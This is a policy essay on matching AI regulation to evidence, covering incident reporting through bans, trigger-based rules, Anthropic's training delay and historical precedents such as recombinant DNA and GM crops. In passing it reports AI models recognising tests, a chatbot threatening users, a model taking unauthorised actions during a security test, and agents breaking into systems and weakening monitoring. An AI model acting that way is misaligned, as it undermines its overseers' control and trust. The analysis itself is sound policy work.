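After ranking its risks, a regulator still has to choose a measure for each. Measures range from asking developers to report accidents to banning a technology altogether. Modest evidence is enough for a cheap rule that lawmakers could repeal next year, but a rule needs stronger evidence the more it costs and the harder it is to undo.

### From incident reports to bans

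The table ranks seven measures roughly by how much evidence they need. If the harm is more serious or harder to reverse, all of them need less evidence, but their order rarely changes.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Cost if the risk is unreal | What regulators learn if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A plausible path to harm | Staff time | How often systems fail, and how |
| Disclosure | A plausible path to harm | Paperwork and some lost secrecy | What developers already know |
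| Testing | A specific danger to test for | Fees and a short delay | Whether a model has the dangerous ability |
| Security duties | Something worth stealing and people who want it | Money and slower research | Where defences are weak and who attacks them |
| Licensing | Serious harm from a class of systems, and a way to tell safe ones from dangerous ones | Delay and less competition | What developers plan to build |
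| Limits on release | Good evidence that a particular model is dangerous | Benefits that users and researchers lose | A little, if a small group uses the model first |
| Bans | Strong evidence of a grave danger that lesser measures cannot handle | Everything the technology would have provided | Almost nothing |

Incident reporting is useful on almost any view of AI. A law could require developers to report how many tasks their agents complete and how often they misbehave. Those figures would give a failure rate, which can't be calculated from the 19 cases OpenAI has published. Even if loss of control turned out to be impossible, the records would help engineers fix faulty software.

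Disclosure lets officials see the results of tests that developers have already run. But a company can write documents that do little more than satisfy the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for a California law in addition to the one it already had.

Testing costs more, and someone has to specify the danger, because nobody can test for "catastrophe" in general. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, since models can often recognise tests.

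Security duties mostly protect a model's weights from thieves. They would be useful even if no model ever became dangerous, because weights are valuable trade secrets. Looking for weaknesses can also uncover many of them. Anthropic, for example, found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Licensing is a much bigger step because officials decide who may build or sell a system. To do this well, they need a reliable way to tell which applications to refuse, and they don't yet have one for catastrophic risks. Large companies can also pay for lawyers and withstand delays more easily than small ones.

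The evidence needed to justify a limit on release depends heavily on what people can undo. Nobody can recall published model weights, so a short delay before publication keeps a valuable option open and needs less evidence than withdrawing a system that hospitals already rely on.

Regulators learn almost nothing from a ban, because nobody builds the system that would show whether the fear was justified. The economic loss from a ban depends on what it covers. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* discusses a proposal for the United States and China to pause research on the most advanced AI for a couple of years, and argues that existing systems could still drive years of innovation and growth. If so, a temporary pause would sacrifice far less innovation and growth than a ban on AI.

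### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Many people accept that stricter rules need better evidence but disagree about how much is enough. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before pursuing "highly committal" policies. Members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. They said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

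By 2025, Bommasani's group was asking governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and monitor harms after release. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who risk breaking a developer's terms of service because they often have to get around a model's safeguards to study it. The group noted that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials usually count trials or observational data as evidence, while economic officials also use theoretical forecasts.

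Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof favours action on some risks over others, because the evidence depends on who produces it and what is easy to study. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers can also measure openly hostile statements about a group of people much more easily than subtle bias. Many researchers come from similar backgrounds, so they may miss problems such as caste discrimination in India.

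Money may distort the evidence too. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their funding. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The article was later amended to note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, and the group has since declared such ties in print. The suspicion has precedent, since tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

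Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, as their example of an unprecedented harm. Like the Exxon Valdez spill, the disaster is a good warning against trusting a clean record. But engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and managers overrode some who argued against the launch. The case is therefore a better argument for reporting near misses than for acting without evidence.

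Knowing that evidence is biased also doesn't establish whether the risk is overstated or understated. Developers might hide their worst test results, making the risk look smaller than it is, or they might exaggerate the risk to seem indispensable to regulators, a possibility that Hiscott raises. In either case the remedy is to get better evidence, and the two sides largely agree on this.

The remaining dispute is mostly about which rules count as highly committal. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule,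 because the rule would help reduce that ignorance.

The distinction between process and substantive requirements is useful, but many bills contain both. SB 1047 would have required safety plans, a process requirement, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a substantive one. People who wanted strong evidence for the whole bill set too high a standard for the safety plans, though perhaps not for the limit on releases.

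### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence without first settling which risks are real:

- **Institutions:** governments set up institutes to study risks and evaluate systems.
- **Documents:** developers register their most advanced models, describe their basic features and intended behaviour, assess the risks themselves and have outsiders assess them too. They also report their plans for reducing risks, the effects they see after release, their security measures, their use of computing power and any procedures for shutting a model down.
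- **Scrutiny:** authorities see all these documents and the public sees redacted versions. Courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- **Other duties:** developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

Without this scrutiny, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. If every developer had to assess its risks in writing, a developer with nothing on file would look careless.

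They also checked how many of the goals each of seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025. The table counts their results.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

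None of the seven let courts compare developers' documents in this way, and none fully required independent risk assessments. Only the EU required developers to monitor their models' effects after release.

The scores for Brazil and Canada were too high even then. Brazil's relied on a bill that only its Senate had passed, and Canada's four partial scores relied on a bill that had lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The American score is now too low, because California has since passed a law that covers safety frameworks, serious incidents and whistleblowers. The totals also weight every goal equally, although an independent assessment would give a regulator far more information than a label on a picture.

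Developers may object to the burden of these duties, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. That is less reassuring for smaller companies that have made no such promises, so it makes sense to apply the heavier duties only to the most advanced models. Casper and colleagues would identify those models partly by how much money or computing power went into them. They admit that both are poor proxies for danger, but a mistake would usually mean only that a harmless company had to register.

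A more serious limitation is that documents do not prevent harm. The goal on shutdown, for example, is for developers to record whether they have a way to shut a model down. A developer could comply by reporting that it has none.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree about catastrophic AI risk, so they look for policies that make sense whoever is right. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay that gave their newsletter its name, they propose resilience, which means acting before a disaster so that it does less damage. They divide the measures into four groups:

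1. Protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Build the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and more technical experts in government.
3. Strengthen defences directly, with early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for people who defend computer networks.
4. Spread AI and control over it more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

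They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens with AI. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook. Better security in hospitals and power companies protects against hackers whether or not they use AI.

"No regret" is slightly too strong, since a hospital that pays for better security has less to spend on nurses. Someone also has to pay for defences that benefit everyone. *Preparing for Launch*, from IFP, a think tank that shares some of the doubts about licensing, warns that private companies may invest far too little in preventing misuse.

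In a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience. In the United States, resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting almost alone can pressure a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

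Kapoor and Narayanan reject limits on who can develop or obtain powerful AI mainly because they think the limits would not last. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But many organisations already know how to build AI models, and training keeps getting cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to control openly released models and perhaps the publication of research, and these powers could keep growing with each new technology.

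They also argue that limits would make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety. And governments that trusted the limits might neglect other defences, which would make a leak of model weights more damaging.

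These are good arguments against relying on limits alone. They are weaker against a short delay, because a few months could be enough to fix software that a new model can attack. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they say testing models before release could give defenders more time.

### If the catastrophic risk is high

Most measures in the first three groups would also help if the catastrophic risk were high, at least against attacks by people. For example, DNA screening and network security would matter more if AI made attackers stronger. RAND similarly argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risk becomes more severe. Resilience can do a lot to limit the harm from a long blackout, but it can't help after extinction because nobody would be left to recover.

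Incident reports and early warnings help if harm starts small and someone has the power to respond, but they would fail if the first serious incident were already out of control. A regulator that took that possibility seriously would also want the power to stop a company's training or internal use of a model before its public release.

The fourth group does worst. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Having several competing regulators could also be a problem, because a developer with a dangerous model might need approval from only the most lenient one.

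Kapoor and Narayanan's approach also depends on how fast AI changes. They expect its effects on society to take decades, which would leave time to build defences in thousands of schools, hospitals and agencies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that overturns such expectations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a follow-up that attackers, unlike ordinary businesses, do not need to reorganise slowly around a new tool. If abilities improve faster than defences, limits on release become more valuable, even if they last only months.

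A government could therefore adopt the first three groups now and decide on each open release after testing the model. It would lose little if the catastrophic risk were negligible, and it would avoid the only irreversible mistake on the list.

### Rules with triggers

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. A trigger-based rule, or if-then commitment, specifies a finding and the measure it would trigger. A Transformer article published during the debate over SB 1047 gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and would have to store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

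Until someone finds the dangerous ability, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing. Sceptics can accept the rule because, if they are right, it should never come into force. Bommasani's group has also called for plans that match possible findings to policy responses.

Such rules can fail because the trigger is vague. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would block models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that Amodei suggests no figures for these levels and would let a qualified agency set them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving governments the power to block models but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap on the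 computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could measure more easily.

Testing a model just before release can also be too late, because the company's own staff may have been using it for months and thieves may already have copied it. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Laws can come too late as well. Transformer warns that if legislators start work only after a model crosses the threshold, the rule might take another two years.

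Without enforcement, a company under competitive pressure can ignore its own trigger. Transformer points to reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI and suggests a compromise, in which the law requires companies to write and keep commitments but lets them decide the content. This avoids writing immature tests into law, but it lets each company choose a trigger it does not expect to reach.

A hypothetical rule shows how a regulator could avoid these problems. Independent testers ask 100 novices to complete a harmless imitation of a step in making a weapon, half using the model and half using only a search engine. The developer cannot publish the model's weights until the test is finished, so it gains nothing by delaying the test. If the novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as the others, the developer still cannot publish the weights. The regulator reviews the rule each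 year and lifts the restriction if better defences make the ability harmless.

A regulatory measure also has to exist before anyone needs it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Governments need much less evidence to justify developing ways to verify a slowdown than to justify imposing one. Without those tools, a government might discover a danger and have no practical way to respond.

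### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

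Earlier pauses had followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by one of its models during a British government security test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. The November delay came before any new failure, but it was not purely speculative. Amodei had argued in June that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had already shown that advanced AI posed real cybersecurity risks.

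Lifland's group modeled how long the delay would postpone dangerous abilities and got a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the delay applies to only one stage of training, while the company's other research continues.

The same model suggests that waiting before using new AI models for AI research would delay automation more. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The model predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These figures are uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions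 about how AI will speed up its own development.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His complaint is fair if the purpose is to put off superintelligence, but one of the stated reasons for the delay was to improve Anthropic's security, which the two-to-three-day estimate does not measure. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. If these staff make the model weights much harder to steal, six weeks could be worthwhile even though dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon.

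The delay needed little evidence to justify it as a precaution, because it was short and Anthropic could end it at any time. Its weakness as a model for regulation is that, as *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work planned for that time, and Anthropic alone decides when that work is good enough. A regulator could fix this by having independent evaluators inside the company confirm the dates and check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit such evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither gives them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

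## How regulators handled earlier uncertain technologies

Governments have had to decide about uncertain dangers before, and for several older technologies the outcomes are now known. These cases can be used to check whether the steps described so far would have led to better decisions than the ones officials made.

Hindsight can also make a reasonable precaution look like a mistake. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, warns against judging a precaution by the disasters that never happened or the benefits that came later, since nobody could know either outcome at the time.

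### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that step. Within two years a new enzyme had made splicing much easier, so many laboratories could soon attempt it.

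Scientists feared that an altered bacterium would escape and spread a cancer gene, a toxin or resistance to antibiotics. They had some evidence for the cancer risk, since the virus SV40 made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. But several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no apparent change in their cancer rates. Nobody had established whether K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become a dangerous germ or pass its new genes to other bacteria in the gut.

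In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and scientists universally observed it.

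About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had helped to launch it, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers. Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the participants agreed, with only four or five voting against, that most work could resume under precautions matched to the hazard but that some experiments should still wait.

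A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the agreement as interim rules the next day. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the NIH guidelines of 1976 to the meeting. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility, and three levels of biological containment. Scientists working with riskier DNA had to use higher levels of both.

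Fredrickson points out that the experiments scientists thought most hazardous were also the ones that would show whether the hazard was real. A complete ban would have prevented scientists from finding out, but the guidelines let some of the work continue under strict containment. In 1977, a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 being converted into a dangerous germ. The NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978.

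This was a false alarm, at least about K-12, but the burden on research was fairly small. Scientists lost seven months on two kinds of experiment and then spent almost four years competing for scarce high-containment laboratories. The decision also seems reasonable given what people knew in 1974. There was some evidence for the feared chain of events, researchers could test its weakest step, and the pause was easy to end.

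The politics went less well. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, with angry town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court, though he directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines and so was partly judging his own record. Some scientists had warned the conference in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate themselves without involving the public. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is a better model for handling accidents than deliberate misuse.

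### Reactor accidents

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors by requiring that their safety systems withstand a list of specified accidents, called design-basis accidents. The most prominent was a sudden, complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Engineers working from a fixed list know what to build, but the list can draw attention away from anything that isn't on it.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, tried to estimate the chance of every important kind of reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, led it. His team started from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and drew branches for whether each safety system worked or failed. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path.

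Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump fails one time in 100, and the backup pump also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in 10 million years. But if whatever disables the main pump always disables the backup too, they happen together once in 100,000 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts have noticed what the two pumps share, such as a mechanic who services both.

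The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The group still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

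Two months later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building stayed intact, and little radiation got out.

A presidential commission found that nuclear regulators had been preoccupied with large pipe breaks, assuming that a plant able to survive the worst accident could also survive smaller ones. But preparing for large breaks had not prepared anyone for small leaks, which were more likely. Automatic equipment has to react to a large break within seconds, whereas a small leak can go on for hours, and controlling it depends on people understanding what is happening.

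Rasmussen's team found that small leaks contributed more to the overall risk than large breaks. That ranking was far more useful than the estimate of total risk, and regulators could have acted on it without believing that the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000.

They also had a direct warning. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. The reactor was not damaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. A working system for sharing incident reports might have prevented that failure.

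Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite a range from the Rasmussen study for an accident like Three Mile Island, from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. With 70 reactors running, roughly the American total in 1979, that means one such accident every four years or one every 360. The estimates included some human error, although Hansen and Tickner say they left it out. Rasmussen's team counted simple slips, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, but had no good way to count operators misunderstanding the whole situation, as they did at Three Mile Island.

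Regulators can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring risks they cannot quantify. Farber (2012) reports in *Uncertainty* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. One of the decisions Farber cites dates from 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks.

Hansen and Tickner show that the decline of nuclear power in the United States, which many people also blame on excessive caution, began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By September 1974, power companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122, and between 1975 and 1978 they ordered only 11 new ones. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules may still have added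 to the cost of the plants that companies did build.

### Grey goo and nanoparticles

Nanotechnology is the closest precedent for the claim that speculative catastrophes crowd out real hazards, because the field had both. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves from any material around them. If they escaped and kept copying themselves, they might turn all life on Earth into "grey goo". A magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and a Michael Crichton novel in 2002 brought the idea to a wide public.

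The ordinary hazard was that people might inhale or absorb the extremely small manufactured particles that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. Toxicologists had only begun to test these particles, but they knew that fine particles in polluted air harm the lungs, that asbestos fibres cause cancer, and that a material can behave differently when its particles are very small.

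In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could build self-replicating nanoscale machines, and it discussed grey goo only briefly. It gave far more space to nanoparticles, recommending that regulators treat them as new substances even when the same chemical was already sold in larger pieces, that factories and laboratories assume they were hazardous, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

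The grey goo scenario would have failed the checklist for deciding which scenarios to study, because nearly every step depended on a machine that nobody knew how to make. Nanoparticle toxicity would have passed easily, since people were already exposed and researchers could test the uncertain step on animals. In one such test in 2008, long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice similar to that caused by asbestos.

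There is little sign that the fear of grey goo delayed this work. That fear was part of the controversy that led the government to commission the report, which then directed attention to particles. But campaigners had also been demanding a moratorium on nanoparticles, so the government might have ordered a study even if nobody had mentioned grey goo.

The delay came afterwards, when the government declined to fund a research centre on the effects of nanoparticles. The two academies had wanted it to receive £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. In 2007 the government's own science advisers found that it had spent only about £3 million over five years on research into toxicity and effects on health and the environment. The experts had publicly dismissed grey goo by then, so money was not being diverted to that scenario. Ministers gave the real hazard a low priority, much as governments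 did with pandemics.

Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology when he complained about wasting ethical concern on incredible futures. Ridicule of grey goo may have made every warning about nanotechnology easier to ignore, but nobody seems to have measured this. On the available evidence, the speculative fear did more to start work on the real hazard than to delay it.

Farber reaches a similar result with a decision rule that averages the best and worst plausible outcomes, weighted by how pessimistic the official is. Unlike maximin, the rule counts the benefits that people would lose from precautions. Farber thinks it supports strong precautions against climate change but weaker ones for nanotechnology.

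Officials can't dismiss the risk of losing control of AI just because grey goo never happened. In 2004 nobody had built even a crude version of Drexler's machine, whereas AI agents exist and have already broken into outside systems and weakened monitoring.

### Genetically modified crops

Recombinant DNA later allowed companies to sell genetically modified (GM) crops, such as maize that makes its own insecticide. Critics feared that these crops would cause allergies, breed with wild plants or harm insects other than pests. Regulators had reviewed the first crops and found no danger to people who ate them, but they had less evidence about long-term environmental effects. Europeans also had a recent reason to distrust official reassurance, because the British government had admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to people.

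The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. People call this a de facto moratorium because the EU never passed a law imposing it. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had new rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a new maize for food in May 2004.

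The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed handling applications. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe.

American officials estimated that their farmers lost about $300 million a year in maize exports. Other losses are harder to trace. A 2014 analysis of 147 studies from around the world found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. European farmers would probably have gained less, because many already controlled pests well. In 2002 Zambia turned away GM maize sent as food aid during a severe food shortage. Its leaders feared for people's health and also worried about losing exports to Europe.

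Most scientists would now say the fear about food safety was unfounded. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 130 EU-funded research projects, which involved more than 500 independent groups over 25 years, and concluded that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. Some environmental worries were better founded, since weeds have become resistant to the herbicides that farmers spray on certain GM crops, although conventional crops that tolerate herbicides can cause the same problem.

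The moratorium differed from the pause on recombinant DNA in how it could end. The governments tied it to new legislation about labels, so no scientific finding about the crops would have lifted it. The NIH guidelines worked more like trigger-based rules in reverse, because the NIH loosened them in response to evidence of safety. Even after the moratorium ended, many European governments kept farmers from growing GM crops. Two decades later, EU farmers grew only one commercially, a type of maize approved in 1998.

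Whether Europe or the United States was more cautious depended on the risk. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) compared European and American rules on a sample of 100 risks between 1970 and 2004. Europe became more precautionary about GM food, while the United States became more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air and smoking. For a third of the risks, the two were equally strict throughout. Europe's response to GM crops is therefore weak evidence of how Europeans will treat AI.

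### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Smoking and climate change are the standard examples of warnings that governments heard and failed to act on. In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, American tobacco companies responded by questioning the evidence in a newspaper advertisement and promising more research, and they went on disputing the link for decades. Smoking killed around 100 million people in the twentieth century.

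From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists predicted that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet by about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, which is close to what happened. But the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

Casper and colleagues describe this as a "Deny and Delay Playbook", which they say industries also used over acid rain and the ozone layer. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess the subject. The first is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer, who called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill.

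The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show who is right. Someone who said in 1974 that there was little evidence of danger from recombinant DNA would have sounded much the same and been correct. The doctor's argument was bad because there was already strong evidence of harm. A year before the doctor made it, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

Tobacco is a poor argument for regulating speculative scenarios, because by 1965 strong evidence supported the essential steps from cigarettes to cancer deaths, and governments were ignoring a documented harm. It is a much better argument for making companies disclose what they know. Similarly, if Exxon had been required to publish its scientists' climate forecasts in 1980, it would have found it harder to tell the public that nobody could be sure.

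### Counting false alarms

People who favour precaution often claim that missed warnings are common and false alarms are rare. Much of their evidence comes from two volumes by the EU's European Environment Agency. The first, published in 2001, has 14 case studies on subjects such as asbestos, overfishing and antibiotics in animal feed. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, finds that effective action usually came many years or decades after the first credible warning, and in some cases more than a century after.

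British officials reassured the public about mad cow disease by citing a lack of evidence of harm when nobody was looking for any. Vets identified the disease in 1986, and many suspected that it came from scrapie, a disease of sheep, but researchers did not begin testing whether scrapie could pass to cattle until 1996.

The chapter also suggests how to be careful about dangers that nobody has imagined. Before 1974, nobody knew that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. But chemists knew that these gases were artificial, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. Those facts were enough to show that any problem would take many years to go away.

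All 14 cases in the first volume were missed warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but received none they thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the editors named two candidates for future study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the Y2K bug, a fault that many people feared would crash computers on January 1, 2000.

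Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in their chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The table shows how they sorted the 88 cases.

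| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

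The other three genuine false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

The swine flu case had the worst consequences. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the Spanish flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after vaccinating about 40 million people, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

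Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, since every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. But one member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The minutes record no real discussion of this. According to some experts, the head of the government's disease control agency and a few committee members had discussed it during a break and feared that distribution would take too long. They may have been right about the timing, but storing the vaccine would have let officials wait for more evidence before giving injections that could not be undone. Small trials in Britain and on monkeys suggested that the virus was mild, but officials went ahead.

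### Disputes over the count

Critics object to how Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria in an earlier journal article with the same count could label nonexistent risks as real. For example, the article treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. It also treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values.

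The largest category, unsettled evidence, matters even more. Proving that something is harmless is extremely difficult, so a false alarm can stay in this category forever. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. GM crops are in the unsettled category, despite the European Commission's own research. If half of the 32 unsettled cases were false alarms that regulators had acted on, the total number of such false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

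The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. Parents' fear of the MMR vaccine reduced vaccination in Britain, but the case doesn't count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

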